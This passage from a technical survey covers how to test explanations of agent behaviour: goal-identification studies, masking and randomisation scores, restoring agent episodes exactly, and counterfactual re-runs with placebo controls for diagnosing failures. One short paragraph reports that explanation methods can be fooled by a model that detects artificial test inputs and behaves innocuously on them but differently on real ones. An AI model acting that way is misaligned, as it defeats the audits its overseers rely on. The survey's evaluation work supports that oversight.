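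These percentages are rough. They fit multiples of 1/22, which suggests about 22 questions per model, so one answer changes a figure by 4.5 points. The comparison favours AXIS because Gyevnár and colleagues report results for its best round, which they chose using the evaluator's ratings of the explanations. They did not test the explanations on people.

A low prediction score can mean that the explanation is wrong, but also that the evaluator could not use it. The evaluator rated DeepSeek-R1's AXIS explanations as the second most correct of the five, yet with their help it predicted 50% of goals and 50% of next actions correctly, slightly less than without any explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute this to the explanations' length and the number of causes they mention, which seem to have confused the evaluator.

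### Whether people can identify an agent's goal

People can also act as the evaluator. A prediction test avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to letting people judge an explanation's quality, because it asks for an answer that is right or wrong. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 participants to work out what an agent was trying to achieve in the video game Ms. Pacman. The researchers had trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life as soon as possible. An answer was right if it matched the reward used to train the agent.

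Participants saw a situation from the game and an explanation, then chose one of the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Type of explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
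| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influences the next action | 22.5% |

Participants did better than guessing for all four goals only with the video. The chart of expected rewards worked well mainly for the agent trying to lose a life (50.5%), which participants could recognise from the minus sign because no other agent received negative rewards. With the highlighted images, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. This doesn't prove that the images were unfaithful, since they may have correctly shown what influenced the next action, which is not enough to reveal a long-term goal. The video shows only behaviour, so it contains no claim about reasons that could be false.

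Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the highlighted images, they felt confident or very confident in 188 answers, and about 24% of these were right. Those who felt very confident with the description of the next action were right less often (21%) than participants using it overall. Participants also rated their understanding of the agent's goal nearly the same with the video (3.56 out of 5) as with this description (3.50), although the video led to almost twice as many correct answers.

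### Removing what the explanation calls important

Removal tests suit explanations that rank things, such as features or time steps, by how much they mattered. For features, the test is to mask the top-ranked one and see whether the agent's action changes. If masking it changes the action in 60 of 100 situations, while masking a randomly chosen feature does so in only 15, the ranking contains real information about the agent. Without the random comparison, the figure of 60 would be hard to interpret, because some agents react to almost any disturbance.

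To test an explanation that identifies important time steps, researchers randomize the agent's actions at those steps and measure the reward. This test became common with two methods for finding important steps. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EDGE (2021) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward and uses it to identify the steps that matter. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing the total reward. The important steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these are mostly the moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, because random movements do little harm while the ball is moving away.

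To score a ranking, researchers find the stretch of the episode with the highest average importance. They then run the episode again up to that point, force random actions throughout the stretch, and let the agent play on from there. *RICE* (2024), a later method that builds on StateMask, gives the score as

$$F = \log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

Here $d$ is the average change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the number of steps in the stretch, and $L$ is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. EDGE originally had the two terms in the opposite order, so a lower score was better there.

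Suppose winning a game of Pong is worth +1 and losing it −1, so $d_{\max} = 2$. The episode has 100 steps, the explanation picks out a stretch of ten, and random actions there change the reward by 1.2 on average. With natural logarithms, the score is

$$F = \log\frac{1.2}{2} - \log\frac{10}{100} = -0.51 + 2.30 = 1.79$$

A score of zero means that the stretch's share of the possible change in reward equals its share of the episode's length. The second term prevents an explanation from scoring well by marking most of the episode as important, but it can also give trivial findings a high score. If random actions at a single step changed the reward by only 0.12, the score would be $\log 0.06 - \log 0.01$, or 1.79. The ten-step stretch gets the same score, although it accounts for 60% of the possible change and the single step for 6%. Researchers should therefore report $d$ and $l$ as well. If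 the reward does not change, the logarithm is undefined, and the average score depends on how researchers treat such cases.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the score for 500 episodes of each agent, and StateMask beat EDGE and two other methods in every game. They also used each method to select 10% of steps, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's selection, 63 with EDGE's and 0.4 with that of a method based on the agent's own estimates of future reward. In a survey of 41 people, most thought StateMask's selections fitted their intuition best, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

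Later comparisons are less one-sided. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several cooperating agents. In its Pong test, taking random actions at the steps each method chose lowered the reward by 15% for the new method, 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. This put EDGE slightly ahead of StateMask in the same game, though probably under different conditions. The paper also reports a "fidelity" of 0.92 for its own method and 0.78 for StateMask, but it uses the word for how similarly different agents behave when the same steps are masked. Fidelity scores from different papers are comparable only if their definitions match.

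*RICE* tests whether a ranking is useful by restarting an agent's training from the steps it identifies. For a simulated driving agent, this raised the reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when training restarted from randomly chosen steps. For a simulated hopping robot, the reward rose from 3,559 to 3,664 with the ranking and to 3,649 with random steps, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the choice of steps.

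### When the edit causes the change

An edit can create a situation that the agent would never meet. In Crafter, software could give the agent an iron pickaxe while the record of its achievements still shows that it has never made one. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause may be the contradiction rather than the pickaxe. Similarly, with a language-model agent such as the refund agent, deleting the outdated document from its history but leaving the calculation that quotes it produces a history that no real episode would contain. FAX's guidelines treat impossible situations as inconclusive, but someone still has to recognise them.

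Climent and colleagues mention research showing that explanation methods based on altered inputs can be deliberately fooled. A model that detects artificial inputs can produce innocuous outputs for them and behave differently on real ones.

The result also depends on what replaces the masked part. Suppose the refund agent takes its amount from the document it has opened. If a tester deletes the document's text, the agent might pass the ticket to a colleague. If the tester substitutes the current version, the agent pays 15 euros. If the tester substitutes another outdated version that also gives 20 euros, the refund stays the same, and the document looks unimportant. The replacement should therefore match the explanation. To test whether the refund was wrong because the document was outdated, the tester should substitute the current version.

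Random actions are a particularly crude replacement. They show where a bad action would do harm, which in Pong is whenever the ball is near the paddle, whether the agent goes on to win or lose. If the agent lost, this doesn't explain what was wrong with the action it took. For the refund agent, it isn't clear what a random action would be, since opening a randomly chosen document and sending the customer a random message would be very different tests.

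Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may also miss two important steps in the same episode if one raises the reward and the other lowers it by a similar amount. Randomising both would leave the total reward roughly unchanged, so both would look unimportant.

### A good average and the episode in question

Researchers usually report fidelity as an average over many situations or episodes, which is appropriate for choosing between explanation methods. The average is less useful for investigating a failure, because failures are often rare and contribute little to it. For example, a substitute that matches an agent's decisions in 950 successful episodes but in none of 50 failed ones reproduces 95% of the episodes without explaining any of the failures.

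Scoring failures separately helps, but even a method that is right about 80% of failures may be wrong about the one being investigated. For the refund agent, the useful test is to rerun it from just before action 4 with the current policy instead of the outdated one, and see whether it still pays 20 euros.

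## Restoring an episode to an earlier state

To rerun the refund agent from just before action 4, the tester has to restore everything to how it was at that moment. If the order still shows the 20 euros paid in the original episode, the agent might decline to pay again, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the current policy had prevented the mistake. A rerun can test an explanation only if the change under test is the only relevant difference from the original.

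### What a restore has to cover

Restoring an episode means restoring running processes as well as files and databases, because a coding agent may have started a server in the background or loaded data into an open Python session. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain why files and processes have to be restored together. A program left running while the files are restored may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist, and a program restored without its files works with files that have since changed. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves both at each restore point.

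Saving files alone is enough to restore some agents. For this to work, according to *TenonAgent* (2026), every action must run in a new process that ends before the next action starts, all lasting changes must go into known folders, and the controlling software must keep the agent's history elsewhere. A background server or an open network connection breaks these conditions.

Simulated environments often use random numbers, for example to decide whether a tool call fails. A random number generator turns a starting value, called a seed, into a fixed list of numbers. A restored episode needs both the same seed and the same position in that list to continue as the original did.

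What an agent finds can change over time. If the shop has replaced its refund policy since the original episode, a search today may return different documents. Credentials also expire, and some systems withhold them on purpose. When the system in *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a copy from a saved checkpoint, it removes expired or revoked permissions. This is sensible for security, but the copy may then fail because it lacks access that the original agent had.

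The agent must also see the same history, including the parts that many logs omit. Some changes are outside the tester's control. The system built by Dong and colleagues restores only what is inside its isolated environment, so reversing a write to a remote database requires the database operator's cooperation.

### Snapshots, re-execution and reconstruction from logs

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment that a tester can load later. It can preserve things that are missing from the logs, such as the memory of a running program, but someone has to take it during the original episode. Loading it can also fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried copying saved database files back into AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as messaging, playing music and making payments. AppWorld kept using the databases it had already loaded into memory. It gave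 no error message, and the researchers noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the contents.

Without a snapshot, a tester can start from a clean environment and execute the recorded actions again in order, without querying the model. Gonuguntla (2026) did this with coding agents in *The Replay Gap*, using software to re-execute 11,702 actions and rebuild 708 intermediate states. The software compared each action's return code, a number that indicates whether a command succeeded, with the recorded one, and only one differed. This is reassuring, but two commands can return the same code and still produce different output or files. Re-execution can also do harm outside a test environment. For example, repeating the refund agent's action 6 on the shop's live system would pay the customer twice.

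The third method, reconstruction from logs, avoids repeating such actions. Software restarts the agent's program and answers each request to the model or a tool with the recorded response. SymTrace, the system presented in *Repair or Resample*, first checks that each request matches the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. At the chosen step, the software stops supplying recorded responses and the agent continues live.

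The researchers compared SymTrace with restarting the whole task on 536 failed episodes. The same failure reappeared in 81% of attempts with SymTrace and 68% with full restarts. SymTrace rebuilt the steps before the chosen point exactly every time, but in 71% of cases there were only two or three of them. Its advantage over a full restart was 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points where it could reuse at least nine steps. The outside world also changed between runs. In one episode, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in the re-run because it had received too many requests.

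A recorded response does not recreate the change it reports. This hardly matters when the refund agent is re-run from before action 4, because the agent has only read things up to then. In a re-run from before action 7, however, the agent's history would include a 20-euro payment it had made that was missing from a test payment system, and an agent that looked it up would find the contradiction.

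Reconstruction also depends on complete recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a similar tool in which developers mark the calls to record. The tool executes any call they forgot to mark, which is dangerous if that call issues a payment. Recorded responses can also be wrong for code that reads a clock or a database, because its result depends on more than the recorded input.

### Exact matches and matches in distribution

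Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for a restored state. An exact match means the restored run continues identically to the original, given the same rule for choosing actions and the same random numbers. A match in distribution means that, over many runs, continuing from the restored state produces the same mix of results as continuing from the original, even though individual runs differ.

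Whether a restoration needs an exact match or only a match in distribution depends on the causal claim. The claim "This refund would have been right if the agent had opened the current policy, with every chance event as it was" is about one course of events, so testing it requires an exact match. The claim "Opening the current policy makes the right refund more likely from this point" is about probabilities, so a match in distribution is enough.

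Suppose the payment service randomly rejects one call in five and the agent gives up after a rejection. The payment went through in the original episode. A tester supplies the current policy and re-runs the episode once, but this time the service rejects the payment. The customer gets nothing, so the explanation looks wrong. The payment would have gone through if the re-run had used the original random numbers. If those numbers aren't available, the tester has to compare repeated re-runs with and without the change.

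Even after an exact restoration, random outcomes can differ between runs. If the tools share a random generator and the changed run makes an extra tool call before the payment, that call takes the random number the payment would have used, and every later call gets a different number too. Giving each tool its own generator limits this problem.

### Why a hosted model may not repeat itself

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of each next token is. The same input often gives different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token with the highest score and so should give the same output each time. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical requests at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, and 9% with a small open model.

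The cause is mostly rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines that identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same input. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

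At higher temperatures, these numerical variations can change which token is chosen even without a near-tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they have a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Some providers also give users less control. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

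Small differences accumulate over an agent's many calls. Gonuguntla continued episodes from rebuilt states with the same model at temperature 0. One model took at least one different action in about half of the continuations, and a smaller model, compressed differently, did so in 90 to 96%. None of the 359 continuations changed whether the task succeeded, but these agents solved at most 3% of tasks, so few successes could have become failures.

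People who run a model themselves can make it repeatable, but they need what *CoRun* (2026) calls batch invariance, meaning that a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, both offer such a mode, according to *Detent* (2026). Repeatability used to slow processing considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a single request that required repeatability and cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. *BlockLock* (2026) finds that vLLM's mode more than doubles response time, but presents an alternative that adds only 5 to 7%.

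Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried both arrangements. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave identical output. Through an outside provider, at temperature 1 and with the same seed, none of four repeated calls did. The sample is tiny and the provider may have ignored the seed, but researchers who use a hosted model should plan for outputs that match only in distribution unless they have measured a closer match.

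### Copies that agreed with one another but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether identical-looking snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls can fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed rule that always selected the right action and retried after a failure. Any difference between two continuations therefore had to come from the environment.

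The researchers saved 24 states partway through episodes and restored five copies of each. Every copy had the same fingerprint as its saved state. In a separate check, the fingerprint revealed all 45 changes that the researchers made to single fields. However, it could not reveal anything missing from the snapshot, which did not include the position in the random number list.

With one seed per state, the results were as follows.

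| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by re-executing recorded actions, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Copy with the random position restored, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

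If the live run had used twelve random numbers before the snapshot, its next tool call would use the thirteenth. Each restored copy started in a freshly seeded process, so all five copies were at the same position in the list, but it was not the live run's position. The copies therefore agreed with one another even when they were all wrong. They differed from the live run about as often as Pakhomov and Nijkamp would expect from unrelated random numbers, 45% at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one.

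Without a fixed seed, the restored copies differed from each other in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so anyone who compared them would have noticed the problem. Fixing the seed, a common precaution, hid it. Comparing a restored copy with the live run reveals the problem whether or not the seed is fixed. Re-executing the recorded actions worked because it drew the same random numbers on the way to the saved state.

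The final grade never differed, because the rule could retry each step up to ten times, so a failed call delayed success without preventing it. A researcher who checked only outcomes would have reported perfect restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the differences would affect a language model, but a model that receives an error message might well change its plan.

### How the check changes the verdict on a restored episode

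Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied restoring real failures from old logs. They took all 71 failed episodes from 147 AppWorld episodes by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again, unchanged and without any model calls. One version used the seed from the recorded settings, and the other also reset the random generator to that seed before every interaction. They ran each version twice and counted an episode only if both runs matched the original.

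| What had to match the original | Seed from the recorded settings | Generator reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The verdict is the benchmark's result, success or failure, and the number of tests passed and failed. One episode did not finish within the time limit, so no count reaches 71.

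The number of episodes that pass the strict check changes by 26 depending on how random numbers are handled. Most of this difference comes from login tokens, the strings of characters that prove an agent has logged in. AppWorld generates them partly at random, and 25 of the 29 rejected episodes failed the check because a printed token had a different expiry time. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code run to the end, 24 of these 25 produced the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other was the one that ran out of time. Ignoring the printed text is reasonable when the remaining actions are fixed, but a live agent would read that text and could respond to it.

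In the other four rejected episodes, the printed output and the verdict matched but the databases did not, so a check of the verdict alone would have accepted all four. The database differences included password-reset codes in users' phone records.

Even the strict check can miss a difference that matters later. In one episode, the agent logged in to its music account 20 times but printed only the first token. Every login produced the same token when the generator was reset each time, but a new one when it wasn't. Both versions passed the strict check because the printed token and the databases matched.

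Liu and Lu then added a short program to the end of both versions. It logged out with the latest token, then tried to create a playlist with the first one. When the two tokens were the same, logging out had cancelled the first token, so AppWorld refused the request. When they were different, the first token still worked and the playlist was created. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the databases that the check compared. When Liu and Lu made the tokens the same in both versions, the difference in results disappeared. This is a single case, using a program written to expose the hidden state, so it does not show how often such state affects a real re-run.

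### What to report and what it costs

A report on a re-run should begin by stating whether the re-run needs to match the original exactly or only in distribution, and how closely the restored run matched the original when nothing had been changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend setting the acceptable level of agreement in advance and measuring agreement with the same model provider that the experiment uses. For an exact match, the comparison should cover individual tool results as well as the final grade. For a match in distribution, it should compare repeated continuations on a named measure, such as the success rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend counting restorations that crashed or never reached the intended state, since leaving these out makes the method look more reliable than it is.

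If the original run is over, a tester can execute the rest of the recorded actions from the restored state and compare the results with the log. This takes no model calls, so testing whether the model would choose the same actions again requires a separate comparison.

The report should also say what the tester compared and when. In AppWorld, running the grader can change which database the export software reads. Liu and Lu exported the databases before grading. If they had exported them afterwards, their strict check would have accepted 35 and 58 episodes instead of 42 and 68, even though the grader had not altered the original data. They list unfinished runs as unknown, separately from mismatches.

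Restoring a state usually takes little time compared with running the agent from that state, which needs new model calls. Dong and colleagues measured the following times for coding agents. E2B and CubeSandbox save the whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and re-execute earlier actions | – | 14.2 s |
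| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

At these speeds, 1,000 consecutive restores would take almost four hours by re-execution, seven minutes with E2B and two seconds with DeltaBox. Recording for reconstruction takes even less time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per recorded call, which is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds.

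### When restoration is impossible

Many existing logs do not contain enough to restore anything. Solozobov lists six requirements for re-running a recorded decision under changed conditions:

- the exact version of the model
- the full input, including the available tools
- the seed and sampling settings, or a statement of how much the results vary
- what any monitoring system could see
- the permissions and rules in force
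- enough information to recreate the environment and the effects of tool calls

None of the logs that Solozobov scored met all the requirements. The model version is often missing. *Repair or Resample* recorded the name of the model it requested but could not confirm which version the provider had run.

Starting the task again from the beginning is a poor substitute for restoring a particular episode. In *Repair or Resample*, the researchers restarted 54 successful episodes three times each with the same settings, and more than half of the 162 attempts failed. A fresh run after a change may therefore succeed by chance. Repeated fresh runs with and without the change can show whether it helps on average, but not whether it would have made the recorded episode succeed.

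If the state before action 7 depends on a payment that nobody can recreate, the tester may still be able to restore the episode to before action 4, when the agent had only read documents, and let it make a new payment in a test copy of the shop. This works for testing the explanation about the outdated policy, but not a claim about the wording of the email, because the agent might never reach the same payment again. If no suitable starting point exists, the tester should leave the causal claim marked as untested and list the missing records so that developers can start saving them.

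## Re-running an episode with one action changed

Suppose a tester re-runs the refund agent from just before action 4, this time with the current policy, and it pays 15 euros. This single success is weak evidence that the outdated policy caused the original mistake, because the agent might have recovered on a second try even without the change. The tester therefore also needs re-runs in which nothing is changed.

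The whole test goes as follows:

1. Restore the state just before the step that the explanation names.
2. Execute a different action in place of the original one and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own until it finishes. This part of the re-run is the continuation.
4. Repeat this several times and record the share of successes.
5. Restore the same state again, execute the agent's original action, and let the agent continue the same number of times. These are the placebo re-runs.
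6. Subtract the success rate of the placebo re-runs from the success rate with the replacement.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the result causal repair. If $r$ of the $k$ continuations with the replacement succeed, and $p$ of the $k$ placebo re-runs do, then

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{r}{k} - \frac{p}{k}$$

Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount in four of five continuations after opening the current policy. In the five placebo re-runs it opens the outdated policy again, but in one of them it notices the date, finds the current version and pays 15 euros. The effect is 4/5 − 1/5, or 60 percentage points. Without the placebo re-runs, the tester would have estimated it at 80 percentage points.

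The placebo repeats the original action instead of letting the agent choose again at that step. If the agent chose again, it might pick the current policy, which is the change being tested, and the comparison would then understate that change's effect. The placebo also goes through the same restoration and restart, so any general effect of restarting cancels out. An error in the restored state can still distort both sides of the comparison.

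### Diagnosing 62 repeatable failures

ReplayRCA uses this test to score language models on how well they diagnose failures. The failed agents worked in OpsWorld, a simulated online shop with customers, orders, refunds, stock and internal documents. Its tasks contain traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. Software checks that the final state of the shop matches the expected one to the cent, so no person or model judges success. Before each re-run, the software repeats the recorded actions and confirms that every response is identical to the original.

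Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the agents would reliably repeat. Small models made 792 first attempts at the harder tasks, and 124 of these failed for reasons other than technical errors or running out of steps. The agents tried each of those tasks twice more, and in 78 cases they failed at least two of the three attempts. The researchers then restarted each of these 78 episodes at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, repeated that action and let the agent continue five times. They kept the 62 episodes in which at most one of the five continuations succeeded. On average, 3.5% of the continuations in these episodes succeeded. The episodes average 66 steps, and 41 come from one agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

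Thirteen models then tried to diagnose the failures. Each was given the task, the list of tools and the complete log, and was told that the episode had failed but not why. It had to name one step and one action to take there instead. The table shows seven of these models. Its last row is a control, in which software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there.

| Diagnoser | Success with the replacement | Effect over placebo, in points | Failures fixed in all five continuations |
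|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 14 |
| None (random step, original action) | 27.7% | −0.6 | 3 |

Restarting the agent at a random step and changing nothing led to success in 27.7% of continuations, far above the 3.5% from the selection stage. This is probably because a random step often falls before the first irreversible action, when the agent can still redo its research. Claude Haiku 5.5's replacement actions led to success 34.5% of the time, only slightly more often than this control. Nearly all of that success came from the replacements, however, because the agent's original actions at the same steps led to success only about 2% of the time.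 Subtracting the original actions' success rate can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher raw success rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but a smaller effect, because it more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway.

The best effect was 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the table does not reliably rank the models. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5's effect rose by 15.2 points, which would have put it fourth.

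Diagnoses of individual failures were less stable than these averages. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures a second time, it named the same step for 74% of them. Its overall effect changed by only 3.5 points, but the effect on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average.

Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Even with the most successful replacement for each failure, 28% of the continuations would still have failed. Some episodes contain several independent mistakes, so correcting one is not enough.

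The experiment included only episodes that the agent failed reliably, so its results provide little evidence about occasional mistakes by strong agents. Reliable failures become scarce as agents improve. In a pilot with a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 first attempts produced only three failures that the agent repeated. When the researchers restarted those episodes without changing anything, 60 to 80% of the continuations succeeded, so none qualified.

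The test costs more than asking a model to read a log. Continuations in the study averaged 6.3 agent steps, and model calls averaged about 12,400 input tokens. At the price assumed earlier, 2 dollars per million input tokens, five continuations with a replacement and five placebos cost about 1.60 dollars. Reading a log of 50,000 tokens once costs 10 cents. Restarting near the beginning of a long episode would cost more than 1.60 dollars.

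### Neighbouring steps with opposite results

In one of the 62 episodes, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the last of its refunds at step 42, sent the customer an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. The final check found a single fault, a missing or incomplete email. The 13 models proposed these changes:

| Replacement | Models | Success with the replacement | Success with the placebo | Effect in points |
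|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The refund at step 42 must have been right, because the check found nothing wrong with the refunds. The replacement therefore introduced a new error, which the agent could not undo because refunds in OpsWorld are irreversible.

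The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43 because the agent still had to write the email after the original refund, and three of its five new attempts led to success. At step 43, the original email had already gone out with the fault in it, and the agent made up for it in only one of the five continuations. With so few continuations, some of this gap could be chance. But a diagnosis that is off by one step can lead a developer to change something that already worked.

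### Agreeing on a step and repairing the failure

Canale and Soulis also estimated the step accuracy of their 13 models, the usual score for model judges. They had no human labels, so they labelled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, agreeing with these labels on 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth in actual repair. Grok 4.7 ranked third by agreement and first by repair. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43.

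The scores differ partly because a label identifies only the step, not the replacement action. Three models wanted to change step 34 in the episode above, and the effect was 60 or 20 points depending on which order they looked up. The repair ranking is also noisy. When the researchers split the failures into random halves and ranked the models by repair on each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average. Other measures are unlikely to correlate strongly with such an unstable ranking, so the figure of 0.43 does not show that labels are nearly worthless. Diagnoses that named the consensus step had a larger average effect than those that named another step, at 48.1 points compared with 30.5.

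Always naming the last step scores well on some labelled benchmarks but badly here. Canale and Soulis told GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every episode but let it choose the new action. The effect of its changes fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. When models chose the final step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, because those episodes lacked only one action at the end.

A separate test covered live supervision, in which a model could replace one irreversible action without knowing whether the episode would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the same failures was 14.5 points lower in this test than when it diagnosed them afterwards. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two.

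### Where the change comes from

In ReplayRCA, the model under test supplies the replacement action. Other methods get the change from elsewhere, which affects what a successful re-run means.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all actions before a step as they were, lets the agent itself choose again at that step, and runs the episode forward many times. Suppose the refund agent opens the outdated policy 60% of the time and always pays what the open policy says. Re-running from action 1, 2, 3 or 4 gives the right refund in 40% of cases, because the agent chooses a policy again in each re-run. Re-running from action 5 or later never does. Shah blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference, here action 4, and calls it the point of commitment.

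The few placebo re-runs in the compensation episode also suggest that the email contributed to the failure, and they don't require another model to write a better one. A placebo at step 42 lets the agent choose again from step 43 onwards, and it succeeded three times in five. A placebo at step 43 lets the agent choose again only after the email, and it succeeded once.

Shah's method cannot find a step at which the agent makes the same bad choice every time, because choosing again changes nothing. ReplayRCA's failures are largely of this kind. The method identified the right step in Shah's tests on small artificial models with a known cause, but Shah reports no results on real agent failures.

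*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write up to three small corrections for each step of a failed episode. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. On programming tasks, where software executed the corrected version, it repaired 41.2%. For web search and medical browsing, a language model predicted whether the corrected episode would succeed, without re-running it. The researchers checked 30 of these predicted repairs on each benchmark by hand and confirmed about 91% for web search and 86% for medical browsing.

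*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents led by a coordinator. A long episode often contains several attempts, each with its own plan, so a language model first splits the log into attempts and suggests a mistake in each. The model then rewrites the coordinator's plan or an instruction the coordinator gave to another agent. The system loads a checkpoint, makes the edit and continues the episode from there, repeating this three times. These runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the two sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier questions from the GAIA benchmark and 49.0% on maths problems.

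SymTrace, the system in *Repair or Resample*, looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a conflict between plan and action. When its rules and a model judge find a symptom, SymTrace returns to that step and adds an instruction that depends on the type of symptom. For repeated actions, for example, the instruction is to take an action that makes progress. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures.

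*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the re-run to improve a diagnosis as well as check it. The method picks a suspicious step and re-runs the episode with a correction designed for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes, the method compares the two runs to revise its diagnosis of where the error is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the correction as a message inserted into the recorded conversation. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model.

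### Controlling for chance recovery

The five methods differ most in what they compare a successful re-run with.

| Method | What happens after the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | The agent continues many times | The recorded outcome |
| CausalFlow | Software executes the later steps, or a model predicts the outcome | None |
| DoVer | The agents continue three times | None from the same checkpoint |
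| SymTrace | The agents continue once | Random step, last step and full restarts |
| REFLECT | The agent continues from the recorded conversation | Placebo and wrong step |

Causal Agent Replay measures the agent's own chance of recovery, so it doesn't need the usual kind of placebo. For the other methods, chance recovery can make a wrong diagnosis look right. The risk is especially high for CausalFlow when the agent makes fresh choices after the correction, because one success in three re-runs is enough. If an agent recovers by itself in 10% of re-runs, at least one of three will succeed 27% of the time, even if the corrections are useless. CausalFlow also repeats this test for every step, so false alarms are more likely in long episodes.

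DoVer is stricter and counts a diagnosis as validated only if at least two of three runs succeed. An agent that recovers unaided in a quarter of re-runs would still meet that standard 16% of the time. Ma and colleagues validated 15 to 16% of diagnoses on the Who&When tasks and 35% on the easier GAIA questions. The unaided recovery rate on these tasks may well be lower than a quarter, but without unaided re-runs from the same checkpoints, nobody can tell how many of the validated diagnoses are right. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticise and revise the final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. Those methods start from the end of the episode, so they don't measure how often the agents would recover from an earlier point.

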